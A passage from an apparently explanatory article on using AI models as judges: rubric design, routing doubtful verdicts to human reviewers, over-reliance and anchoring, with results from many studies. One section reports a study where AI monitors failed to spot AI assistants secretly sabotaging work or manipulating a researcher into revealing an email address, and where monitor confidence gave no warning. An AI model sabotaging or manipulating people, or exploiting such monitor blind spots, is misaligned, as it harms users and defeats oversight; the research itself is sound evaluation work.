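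Werner Geyer of IBM, who helped build a similar tool called MetricMate, told the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab that one of the tool's best features is that it "doesn't require ground truth". This makes a tool easier to use, but He, Naphade and Huang recommend labelling at least a small set of examples by hand before starting, since otherwise people have little evidence of whether a revision helped.

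Revising criteria has worked better where a standard already existed. In *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), an AI asks experts questions about a grading rubric and uses their answers to refine it. The method graded a benchmark of short answers more accurately than existing methods. Explaining an established standard to an AI is probably easier than discovering one's own standard while evaluating.

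Choosing the criteria can also help even when people don't revise them repeatedly. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic tool that generates its own criteria. Two of the researchers had graded 100 product descriptions and marked 49 as bad. With human-chosen criteria, EvalGen produced four checks that caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On outputs from 84 medical conversations, each tool caught about a third of the bad outputs. The research team both chose the criteria and graded the outputs, so the result shows only that people's own criteria can capture their standard better than automatically generated ones.

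*iRULER* (2026) measured the quality of the finished work. The tool helps people define a rubric and then gives them AI feedback based on it, and people produced better work when they used it. Two writing tutors independently scored essays, and their agreement with the AI's scores was between 0.53 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. Better essays don't prove that the AI's scores were accurate, because feedback can be useful even if the accompanying score is wrong.

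### Agreement without accuracy

A person who keeps rewording a criterion until the AI judge agrees with them will stop at a version that agrees, whether or not it is any better. Suppose an AI judge agrees with its user on 70% of cases, and each rewording changes which cases they disagree on but not how many. On a sample of 10 cases, any one version has a 14.9% chance of agreeing with the user on at least 9. If the user tries five versions, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

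1 − (1 − 0.149)⁵ ≈ 0.55

So the user has a better than even chance of finding a version that seems 90% reliable, although none is more than 70% reliable. With a sample of 50 cases, the chance that any version agrees on at least 45 is below 1%. The calculation assumes that the versions are independent, but real rewordings tend to share mistakes, which makes a lucky result less likely.

Testing the final version on fresh cases would show that luck had raised its score, since its agreement would fall back to about 70%. But if the same user labels the fresh cases, the test can't show whether other people would accept that user's standard. In the EvalAssist study, some participants thought an inclusive invitation should mention every holiday, while others thought it should mention no particular culture. One wrote a criterion about keeping gifts within a $40 budget. An AI judge that matched one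 participant's standard perfectly could pass every fresh test that participant set and still be useless to a colleague with a different standard.

Several independent raters can reveal this problem if they haven't helped write the criterion or seen the AI's verdicts. If they agree with each other but not with the AI judge, the wording or the model needs more work. If they disagree among themselves, no wording will satisfy everyone, and whoever is responsible for the evaluation has to decide what the criterion means. The participants in *Prompting in the Dark* would have needed such a decision before sharing an AI judge, because their average agreement with each other was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

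Once someone has decided on the criteria, writing them down can help people agree in their judgements. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work by Shi and colleagues (2025) in which experts refined rubrics that an AI had drafted. People agreed with each other significantly more when they shared a rubric.

The raters also need to know the subject. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed developers of an educational chatbot who recognised that they couldn't define good teaching themselves and asked experts to help. The experts disagreed with the AI judge in some cases. However, they saw its ratings beside the chatbot's answers, which may have anchored them and hidden other disagreements.

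For some purposes, the criteria should fit one person's taste. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 non-programmers built filters for their own social media feeds, so nobody else needed to agree with them. Prompting a language model worked better than labelling examples or writing rules, but people had trouble refining their filters with all three methods.

Factual criteria are different because even unanimous raters can be wrong. If everyone who reads the answer about bond purchases believes that the purchases push mortgage rates up, an AI judge that agrees with them will pass an answer that makes this mistake. Somebody has to look up the right answer and put it into the criteria.

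### Letting people write the facts

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that people write down the facts an answer must contain and the AI only check whether they are there. Search researchers call these facts "nuggets". For the bond question, one nugget might be that bond purchases tend to lower mortgage rates. An expert would mark it as required, and could add the opposite claim as something to avoid.

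In Dietz's prototype, an expert reads answers in random order without knowing which system wrote them, and highlights passages or takes notes on what matters. The AI turns each note into a question, which the expert can edit. For example, it turned a note about crime and the popularity of avocados into a question about how global demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. Before saving a question, the expert sees which passages the AI would count as matches, and can correct wording that is too narrow or too broad. The AI then grades every answer against every question and records its supporting evidence.

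More commonly, an AI proposes criteria or verdicts and people approve them. Dietz's method instead has experts decide what matters before they see an AI's suggestion, which protects them from anchoring. An expert who reviews an AI's list can delete bad items but may not notice what is missing. The method also makes the evaluation less circular. If an AI both chooses the facts and checks for them, an answer may score well just because it resembles what a language model would write. With Dietz's method, anyone who disputes a score can also trace it to a particular fact and the person who wrote it.

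Approving suggested criteria is faster than writing them, though. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, recommends that experts always review and improve the results, and argues that this still saves an enormous amount of time. People also seem to like the help. Eight of EvalGen's nine users were pleasantly surprised that its suggestions reflected the criteria they wanted, and one said that it cured writer's block. But most of them saw the suggestions before writing any criteria of their own, so it is hard to know whether the tool reflected standards they already had or influenced what they wanted.

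Dietz reports no user study of the prototype and no comparison of its accuracy with other methods. Other evidence supports the basic division of labour. Search researchers have used nuggets for about two decades, but people originally did all the matching, which was expensive. The survey of rubrics describes work by Shah and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians wrote the rubrics and AI scoring agents verified them. This achieved the level of agreement found among clinicians at a fraction of the cost.

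The main drawback is that nuggets do not transfer from one question to another, as Dietz notes in another version of the paper. A team testing chatbots on 1,000 questions would need 1,000 lists, whereas a single criterion for clear writing could cover them all. Experts may also miss a fact that none of the answers mentions, so reading a reliable source first would help. Dietz suggests that previewing the matches guards against criteria drift, because experts discover problems with a nugget while writing it. But an expert could also use the preview to adjust the wording until the AI finds the expected matches, so a finished list still needs testing on answers that the expert hasn't seen.

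## Which cases to leave to the AI, and what to show people on the rest

Even with a clear rubric or a list of facts to look for, an AI judge will get some cases wrong, and few teams can have people check every verdict. A common compromise is routing, in which the team accepts the AI's verdict on most cases and sends the rest to people. This improves accuracy only if the team can tell which verdicts are doubtful and people judge those cases better than the AI does.

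### How reliable a one-shot verdict is

AI judges are much more consistent when one piece of work is clearly better than the other. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions, showing them each pair in both orders. A consistent judge should pick the same answer both times. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When all the answers came from a single model, and so differed much less in quality, the figures were 25% and 44%.

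Part of this is chance, because a model may answer the same prompt differently on another run. Graduate students who compared a sample of the same answers also found close pairs harder, and were inconsistent on 33% of them, compared with 15% of the easy pairs. But a different person judged each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreements between people.

A team can run the same check on its own cases by prompting the AI judge a second time with the answers swapped. If the verdict changes, the judge doesn't consistently favor either answer, and the team can record a tie or ask a person. But passing the check doesn't show that a verdict is right, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass every time. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers by adding reworded copies of their existing points. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the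 time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

AI judges also tend to favour their own work, a bias that Feng and colleagues mention. This matters because even the newest models' work can fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. So a team that wants to know whether an AI's report is as good as an employee's shouldn't ask the model that wrote it.

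The verdict can also depend on whether the team asks the AI judge to score each answer or compare two directly. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods conflicted on 23% of pairs when the judge was Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They blame this partly on five-point scales, which often give the same score to answers of different quality. One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge would give each one. Suppose a judge gives two answers a 4 each, but had a 40% chance of giving the first a 5 and a 40% chance of giving the second a 3. If the remaining 60% was on 4 in both cases, the averages are 4.4 and 3.6, which breaks the tie. Together with a finer scale and a similar treatment of comparisons, this reduced conflicts to 15%.

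Asking for reasons first may not help either, at least with small models. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that asking for the verdict before the critique gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, in tests on medical and scientific questions. They suggest that a weaker model's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict.

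Feng and colleagues suspected that AI judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had a judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, inconsistency on close pairs fell by 16%. Most of it remained, so a team still needs a way to find the doubtful verdicts.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Checks like the order swap can be combined into a warning about a particular verdict. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) built a risk score for panels of AI judges that decide by majority vote. Each judge gives a probability that the first of two answers is better. The risk score rises when the panel is close to 50–50, when a judge's probability differs from what the other judges' responses would predict, and when the probabilities shift after the researchers swap the order of the answers or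 change the criteria. The researchers can calculate the score without knowing which answer is actually better.

The researchers tested the score on five sets of cases with known answers, using panels of 5 to 17 models. The majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of cases, or 27% on average. Among the half of the cases with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong on only 15%. But a much simpler measure, how close the panel's average probability was to 50%, brought the error rate down to 17%, so a team that starts with this measure would get most of the benefit.

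The extra signals can help when all the judges make the same mistake. On one pair of chatbot answers, the whole panel chose the answer that the human rater had rejected. A count of votes would mark that verdict as safe, but the judges' probabilities shifted sharply when the answers swapped places, and the case got a risk score of 0.97 out of 1.

A 15% error rate may still be too high for a team to accept verdicts without review. Some of these errors are probably differences of taste, because the chatbot comparisons were scored against people's votes.

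### Why adding a person may not help

Finding a doubtful verdict is useful only if somebody can improve on it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 studies of AI in general and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions, which is discouraging for evaluation, since a verdict is a decision.

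Routing tries to make use of the first exception. An AI judge may be more accurate than people overall and still do worse than they do on a particular group of cases. If a team sends only that group to people, its overall accuracy becomes:

a + s × (h − r)

Here a is the AI's accuracy on all cases, s is the share of cases sent to people, and h and r are the people's and the AI's accuracy on the cases sent to people. Suppose a team sends 20% of cases to people, and the AI would have got 60% of those cases right. Overall accuracy rises by two percentage points if people get 70% of them right, and falls by two if they get 50% right.

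### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The most thorough test of this idea for an AI judge is a fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, had written the sentences for users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was "These elements [phosphorus and nitrogen] act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained raters had checked every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the answer key.

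The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for fact-checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence, selected relevant quotes, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs, about 33 on average, that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 21 of 33 runs found a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.64.

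Running the model 50 times takes more compute than asking it to rate its confidence, but here the repeated runs gave a fairly well-calibrated measure, while GPT-4o's self-reported confidence was uniformly high.

The AI judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and let them research the sentences online without the AI judge. Individually, these people were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict on each sentence, from an average of 5.5 people, was right 80.6% of the time, still well below the AI.

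On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the order was reversed. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the majority of people on 71.3%. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict on all the other sentences and used the people's verdict on these 280, about 14.6% of the total. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, as the formula predicts:

87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 89.3

The improvement is modest partly because the AI judge made many of its mistakes with higher confidence, so people didn't check them. It was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only 111 of those were among the 280 that people judged. Even if people had judged all 280 correctly, the other 125 mistakes would have limited overall accuracy to 93.5%.

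The 89.3% figure may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on. Other thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone, so the finding doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62. Still, a team that copies this method should choose its threshold on one batch of cases and test it on another.

### What to show people on the doubtful cases

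The AI judge had already collected evidence on these sentences, which could save people from starting from nothing. But its verdict was wrong on about four in ten of them, so seeing its work might also mislead people. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help from the AI judge, and the other nine saw different parts of its output, with a warning that the information could be misleading.

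The table gives the accuracy of individual people on the 280 doubtful sentences for the unaided group and four of the displays.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasons and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
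| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.)

Search results with selected quotes were the only display that clearly improved overall accuracy. They helped people on sentences that the AI had judged correctly and did no harm on the others. Adding the AI's reasons and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but it also made people much more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

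This is over-reliance, although the study measured it differently from RAIR and RSR. The researchers compared groups on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, without asking anyone for a first answer before they saw the display. People who saw the AI's reasons and verdicts did worse on these sentences than people who saw nothing. People who saw a verdict with a confidence score also over-relied on it. With the verdict alone, the drop in accuracy was not quite statistically significant.

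Evidence from an AI can help people even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion, because it may have found the right page and misread it. Suppose an AI judge checks the claim that bond purchases push mortgage rates up. It might quote a passage saying that rates fell, overlook the contradiction and accept the claim. A person who sees only the quote has to work out what it implies, and could notice the contradiction. If a fluent explanation appears above the quote, the person may never read the quote closely.

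The unselected search results were much less useful, even though people spent the most time on them. Choosing relevant quotes therefore seems to be the part of the AI's work that saved people effort without steering them towards a verdict.

The display with two opposite verdicts was a simple form of debate. One output argued that the sentence was accurate, the other argued that it was inaccurate, and neither responded to the other. People didn't over-rely on either output, but they learned nothing useful from the two. The display contained twice as much text as the next longest one, so people may have stopped reading. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue for an assigned side, so a better version might be more useful.

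Paying people for accuracy didn't solve over-reliance. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% right. People who saw the AI's reasons and verdicts still did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who worked without them. This suggests that the problem was not just a lack of effort.

### Why the best display depends on the AI's accuracy

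The figures in the table can also show when a team should include the AI's verdict. Compared with quotes alone, reasons and verdicts added 6.7 points when the AI was right and took away about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same on other cases, the fuller display would be better whenever the AI was right on more than:

19 / (19 + 6.7) ≈ 74%

of the cases that people saw. On the 280 doubtful sentences it was right on only 60.5%, so quotes alone were better. On the sentences above the confidence threshold, the AI was right about 92% of the time, and showing its verdict would probably have helped people more than quotes did. But those people would still have been right less often than the AI, so the team should simply accept the AI's verdict there. A display that wins a test on ordinary cases can therefore be the wrong choice after routing.

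An earlier fact-checking experiment found that explanations can mislead people in a way that source passages do not. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check claims using retrieved passages or explanations from ChatGPT. People were about equally accurate with either, and worked faster with the explanations, but they over-relied on explanations that were wrong. Giving them arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance but didn't make them more accurate than passages did. Showing passages and explanations together was no better than showing passages alone.

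The two studies agree on the main point, even though one used ChatGPT in 2023 and the other a specially trained Gemini model. The DeepMind study adds a harder test because it looked at cases that were difficult for the AI judge. Given the earlier result on speed, a team might reasonably choose explanations to save time if mistakes do little harm and the AI is usually right.

People in the DeepMind study could open links and expand sections, but none of these displays let them ask the AI judge a question or dispute its verdict. The study therefore compared the displays with each other and didn't compare one-shot evaluation with conversation. Someone who could ask about the mortgage quote might have exposed the AI's mistake or received an even more persuasive defence of it.

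### How practice changed the result

To test how much routing and quotes could achieve together, Jain and colleagues gave the quotes to a larger group of 264 people and took majority verdicts. These were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, 3.6 points higher than the AI alone. That is about 67 more correct verdicts. At around 5.5 ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour, each additional correct verdict took about an hour and a half of human work. That seems like a lot of work for a routine check but might be worthwhile for a test set that a company will use for years.

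The quotes may not explain all of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from the first round of ratings, whereas the larger group was open to everyone from the earlier experiments, so some of its members had already practised the task. The comparison of ten groups is better evidence because they worked during the same period and shared no members.

In a later wave of experiments, practice made a large difference. Individuals from the same pool were by then right on 82.7% of all the sentences without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. When the doubtful sentences went to these practised raters, overall accuracy was 90.3% if they worked unaided and 90.5% if they saw quotes, so the benefit of the quotes had almost disappeared.

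The fullest display, which showed reasons, verdicts and confidence, now made raters less accurate. On the doubtful sentences, individual accuracy was 70.0% with this display and 74.1% without help. With practice, the raters had probably become better at finding evidence themselves, so the AI's work helped them less, but its conclusions could still mislead them.

For teams that employ the same reviewers for months, this means that a display that helps new reviewers may later slow them down for no benefit. A trial with new recruits would not reveal the problem. Continuing to give reviewers a few randomly chosen cases without the AI's help would be a sensible way to check whether the display is still useful.

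### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Fact-checking suits this arrangement unusually well, because people can look up the answer and the AI's confidence is some guide to its accuracy. In May 2026, a team led by Jain reported a test on a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on expert science, reading comprehension, looking up facts and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. Only the deception task closely resembles AI judging, so the other results concern AI advice in general.

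On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9%, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone. The study was far too small to detect such a difference reliably, so the true effect may be zero. Unlike the DeepMind researchers, this team chose its thresholds on separate questions, which makes the measured gain smaller but more trustworthy.

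One reason for the disappointing result is that people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The questions on which the AI was least confident also tended to be hard for people. The AI got 37.7% of them right and individual people got 28.4%, so handing these questions to people would usually lower accuracy. Routing to unaided people helped most with looking up facts, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, a gain of only three questions.

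The participants were not experts. A chemist might correct many of the AI's mistakes in chemistry, even if the average participant could not. A team should therefore measure how well its own reviewers do on the cases it plans to send them, rather than assume they will do better than the AI wherever it is unsure.

On some tasks, the AI's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. The researchers measured how often GPT-5-mini was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a mixed sample of questions, the best measure of confidence scored 0.81. On the deception tasks, every measure they tried scored about 0.5. Recalibrating the confidence scores can't fix this, because on those tasks they contain no information about which verdicts are wrong.

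This is a serious weakness if a team wants to use an AI judge to catch misbehaviour by other AI systems. In one set of cases, an AI agent might have been secretly sabotaging its work. GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 40% of these cases while highly confident. A team that reviewed only the low-confidence verdicts would have missed many of those mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the low-confidence questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. As in the DeepMind study, most of the benefit came when the AI was right, with people's accuracy rising from 43.5% to 60.9%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance, and they adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time. People tended to favour the first suggestion and dismiss the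 second, even when the second was correct.

Another method split each question into about nine smaller ones on average and asked people to answer the ones the AI was least confident about. This helped on fact lookup and reading comprehension, where the parts could be answered separately. It failed completely on deception. When an AI assistant had been giving gardening advice, for example, the method produced questions about gardening but never asked people whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A team that divides up an evaluation should check that the original question is still among the parts.

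Choosing which cases people see by the type of threat may work better than choosing by the AI's confidence. In one of the deception sets, people noticed when an AI assistant was steering a researcher towards giving away an email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing suspicious links. A team could therefore send possible manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI. But the researchers found this pattern by looking through a small number of mistakes afterwards, so a team would need to test the rule on new cases before relying on it.

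## Whether people should judge before seeing the AI's verdict

The AI judge has usually given a verdict before a doubtful case reaches a person, so the team has to decide whether and when the person sees it. In the AI-first order, a reviewer opens the answer about bond purchases, sees that the AI judge passed it, and confirms or changes that verdict. In the human-first order, the reviewer records a verdict, then sees the AI's and may revise their own. With independent verdicts, the reviewer never sees the AI's verdict, and the team combines the two afterwards, for instance by asking another person to settle disagreements.

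The order matters because of anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which looks for the same effect in AI judges, describes the classic experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. People saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, while those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they are shown and adjust it too little.

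An AI's verdict is a more reasonable starting point than a number spun on a wheel, because it is relevant and often right. Moving towards it does harm only when it is wrong. People who judge first may instead anchor on their own answer. If the person and the AI judge independently, neither verdict can influence the other, but whoever settles a disagreement may still anchor on the verdict they read first.

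### When people see the AI's labels first

Dietz and colleagues cite four works as evidence that assessors conform to an AI's answers, but at least three of them did not test people reviewing AI labels. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, analyse the concepts of trust and distrust, and Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a theory of when explanations help. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, ran experiments on ethical dilemmas and found that people followed an algorithm's advice even after learning things about it that should have made them distrust it.

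In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied a task much closer to reviewing an AI judge's verdicts. They had 410 people label quotes from community conversations by theme. The main set was 200 quotes about health and vaccination in New York, with themes such as the influence of family and friends. Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some participants worked unaided, while others saw labels from a late-2023 version of GPT-4.

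Majorities of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels without seeing the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could see them, depending on the display. The share of suggested labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. If quality were judged by agreement between annotators, their work would have seemed to improve.

GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked. These labels are matters of interpretation, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that people made more mistakes. But labels chosen after seeing GPT-4's suggestions are useless for testing GPT-4. F1 scores fall when labels are missing or unwarranted, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided majorities, while the same labels scored 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed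 the conclusions about the community. Unaided majorities found 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, and majorities who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but took longer, spending 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds for people working unaided. Part of the difference may come from an extra question they were asked about how helpful the suggestions were.

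### A direct test of the order

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared AI-first and human-first judgements on cases with a right answer. The experiments concern AI advice in general, and the AI was simulated. In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. On the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. One group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other group gave their own judgement first.

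The table shows how many people were right about the last case at each step.

| Step | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with no AI assessment on screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's wrong assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's mistaken verdict did far better at first than people who saw the verdict first. But once they saw it, the number who were right fell from 49 of 74 to 32, and their remaining advantage could easily be due to chance. Recording a judgement first did little, if anything, to protect their final decision from the AI's mistake.

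Of the 150 people who confirmed or changed the AI's wrong answer, only 25 kept it, but another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong. The AI's assessment seems to have moved many people part of the way towards its answer, as anchoring would predict. A team that counts only how often reviewers copy a wrong verdict would miss most of this effect, especially if its AI judge gives scores.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer statements and a guilt scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who had not seen the AI's assessment rated guilt at 18 on average, while those who had seen it rated guilt at 28. The advantage of judging first disappeared again once everyone had seen the AI's assessments. By that point, about 31% of the human-first group and 30% of the AI-first group were right on all three cases that the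 AI got wrong.

The main benefit of human-first review may therefore be that it records people's first answers. When the AI is wrong, these are more accurate than their final answers, so a team that keeps only the final answers loses the better judgements.

### Making people stop and think

Asking people to judge first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that people think it through. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before making a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing with a simulated AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

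Some people had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
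| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing undid a little less than half of the harm from the AI's mistakes, but people were no more accurate overall than those who saw the suggestion immediately. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals that the AI got right. If the gain of 19 points and the loss of 5 carried over to other tasks, forcing would be worthwhile when the AI was right on less than:

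19 / (19 + 5) ≈ 79%

of cases. This is a very rough figure because the loss is small and comes from rounded averages. It does suggest using forcing on the doubtful cases that a team routes to people, rather than on every case. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, for example, the AI was right on only about 60% of the doubtful sentences.

The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that recording a judgement works better than a short wait. People also did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they trusted the AI more or liked the system better. Reviewers who are allowed to choose their favourite design may therefore pick one that helps them less.

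Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods failed particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had seen a hint of this difference. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy such thinking find the best replacement ingredient, but it had no clear effect on whether others found it.

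### Why approval becomes routine

People may approve an AI's verdicts because checking them doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the costs of checking against its benefits, though not always consciously. A simplified version of this argument (not the paper's own formula) is that a reviewer checks a verdict when:

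q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, L is the loss from missing it and c is the time checking takes. Suppose an AI judge is wrong on 10% of cases, checking finds half of its mistakes, and the reviewer thinks a missed mistake is as bad as losing 40 minutes. Checking is then worth up to two minutes per case. If the AI judge improves and is wrong on only 2% of cases, checking is worth up to 24 seconds. Approving most verdicts quickly can therefore be a sensible response to a good AI judge, but the remaining mistakes then get through.

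Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in hard mazes, where checking an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, but made no difference in easy ones. Over-reliance fell further when explanations were easier to check and when people were paid more for correct answers. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer, which they think is difficult in most tasks.

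The evidence that effort affects how well people check an AI's work seems stronger than the evidence that pay does. The DeepMind researchers also offered a bonus for accuracy, and people still over-relied on the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check simulated AI labels for carbon dioxide emissions in tables from company reports. They found no consistent effect of bonuses. People accepted more wrong labels when they had to correct every label they marked as wrong. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation.

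Many review tools make disagreement harder in this way, letting a reviewer confirm a verdict with one click but requiring several steps to change it. It might help to have reviewers select a verdict and mark the passage that supports it whether or not they agree with the AI. Beck and colleagues did not test this, and it would slow down review of easy cases.

Outside the laboratory, people can end up approving nearly all of a tool's verdicts. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Of the prisoners it classed as high-risk, only 18% reoffended. The officials probably didn't know this figure, because the tool doesn't display it. Their high rate of agreement gives little sign that their review was correcting the tool's mistakes, though it alone can't show that they were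 careless.

Time pressure makes checking harder. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's advice when they had less time. Fatigue may also lead reviewers to agree passively, so a short trial with fresh reviewers could make AI-first review look safer than it is.

### What judging first costs

People who judge before seeing the AI's verdict need enough time to form a proper judgement. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read conflicting documents about a civic decision and write an essay defending their choice. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot throughout, only in the first third of that time, only in the last third, or not at all.

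When people had 10 minutes to write an essay, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. Both groups rated their own thinking about equally, so reviewers may not notice which order suits them. The chatbot helped people write rather than judging their work, so the result is only suggestive for AI judges. Still, asking reviewers to judge first may help little if they have only a minute per case.

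Judging before seeing the AI's verdict may add less time than it seems to, because showing the verdict first did not save time in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. A team can measure the difference on its own cases before assuming that reviewing a label is quicker than writing one.

People who judge before seeing the AI's verdict also have less support. Dietz warns that even trained experts get tired, judge inconsistently and miss important details when they score long answers alone. The team can reduce this problem by giving judges relevant quotes or a list of required facts, while still hiding the AI's verdict until they have answered.

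People may also defend a wrong first answer. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a computer's prediction, and then adjusted their own in only a minority of cases. Participants in the hotel-review experiment also kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Neither result shows that answering first made people less willing to change their minds, since they might have ignored the AI just as often if they had seen its answer first. To find out, researchers would need to compare people's final answers under both orders, on cases the AI gets right as well as those it gets wrong.

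### Combining independent verdicts

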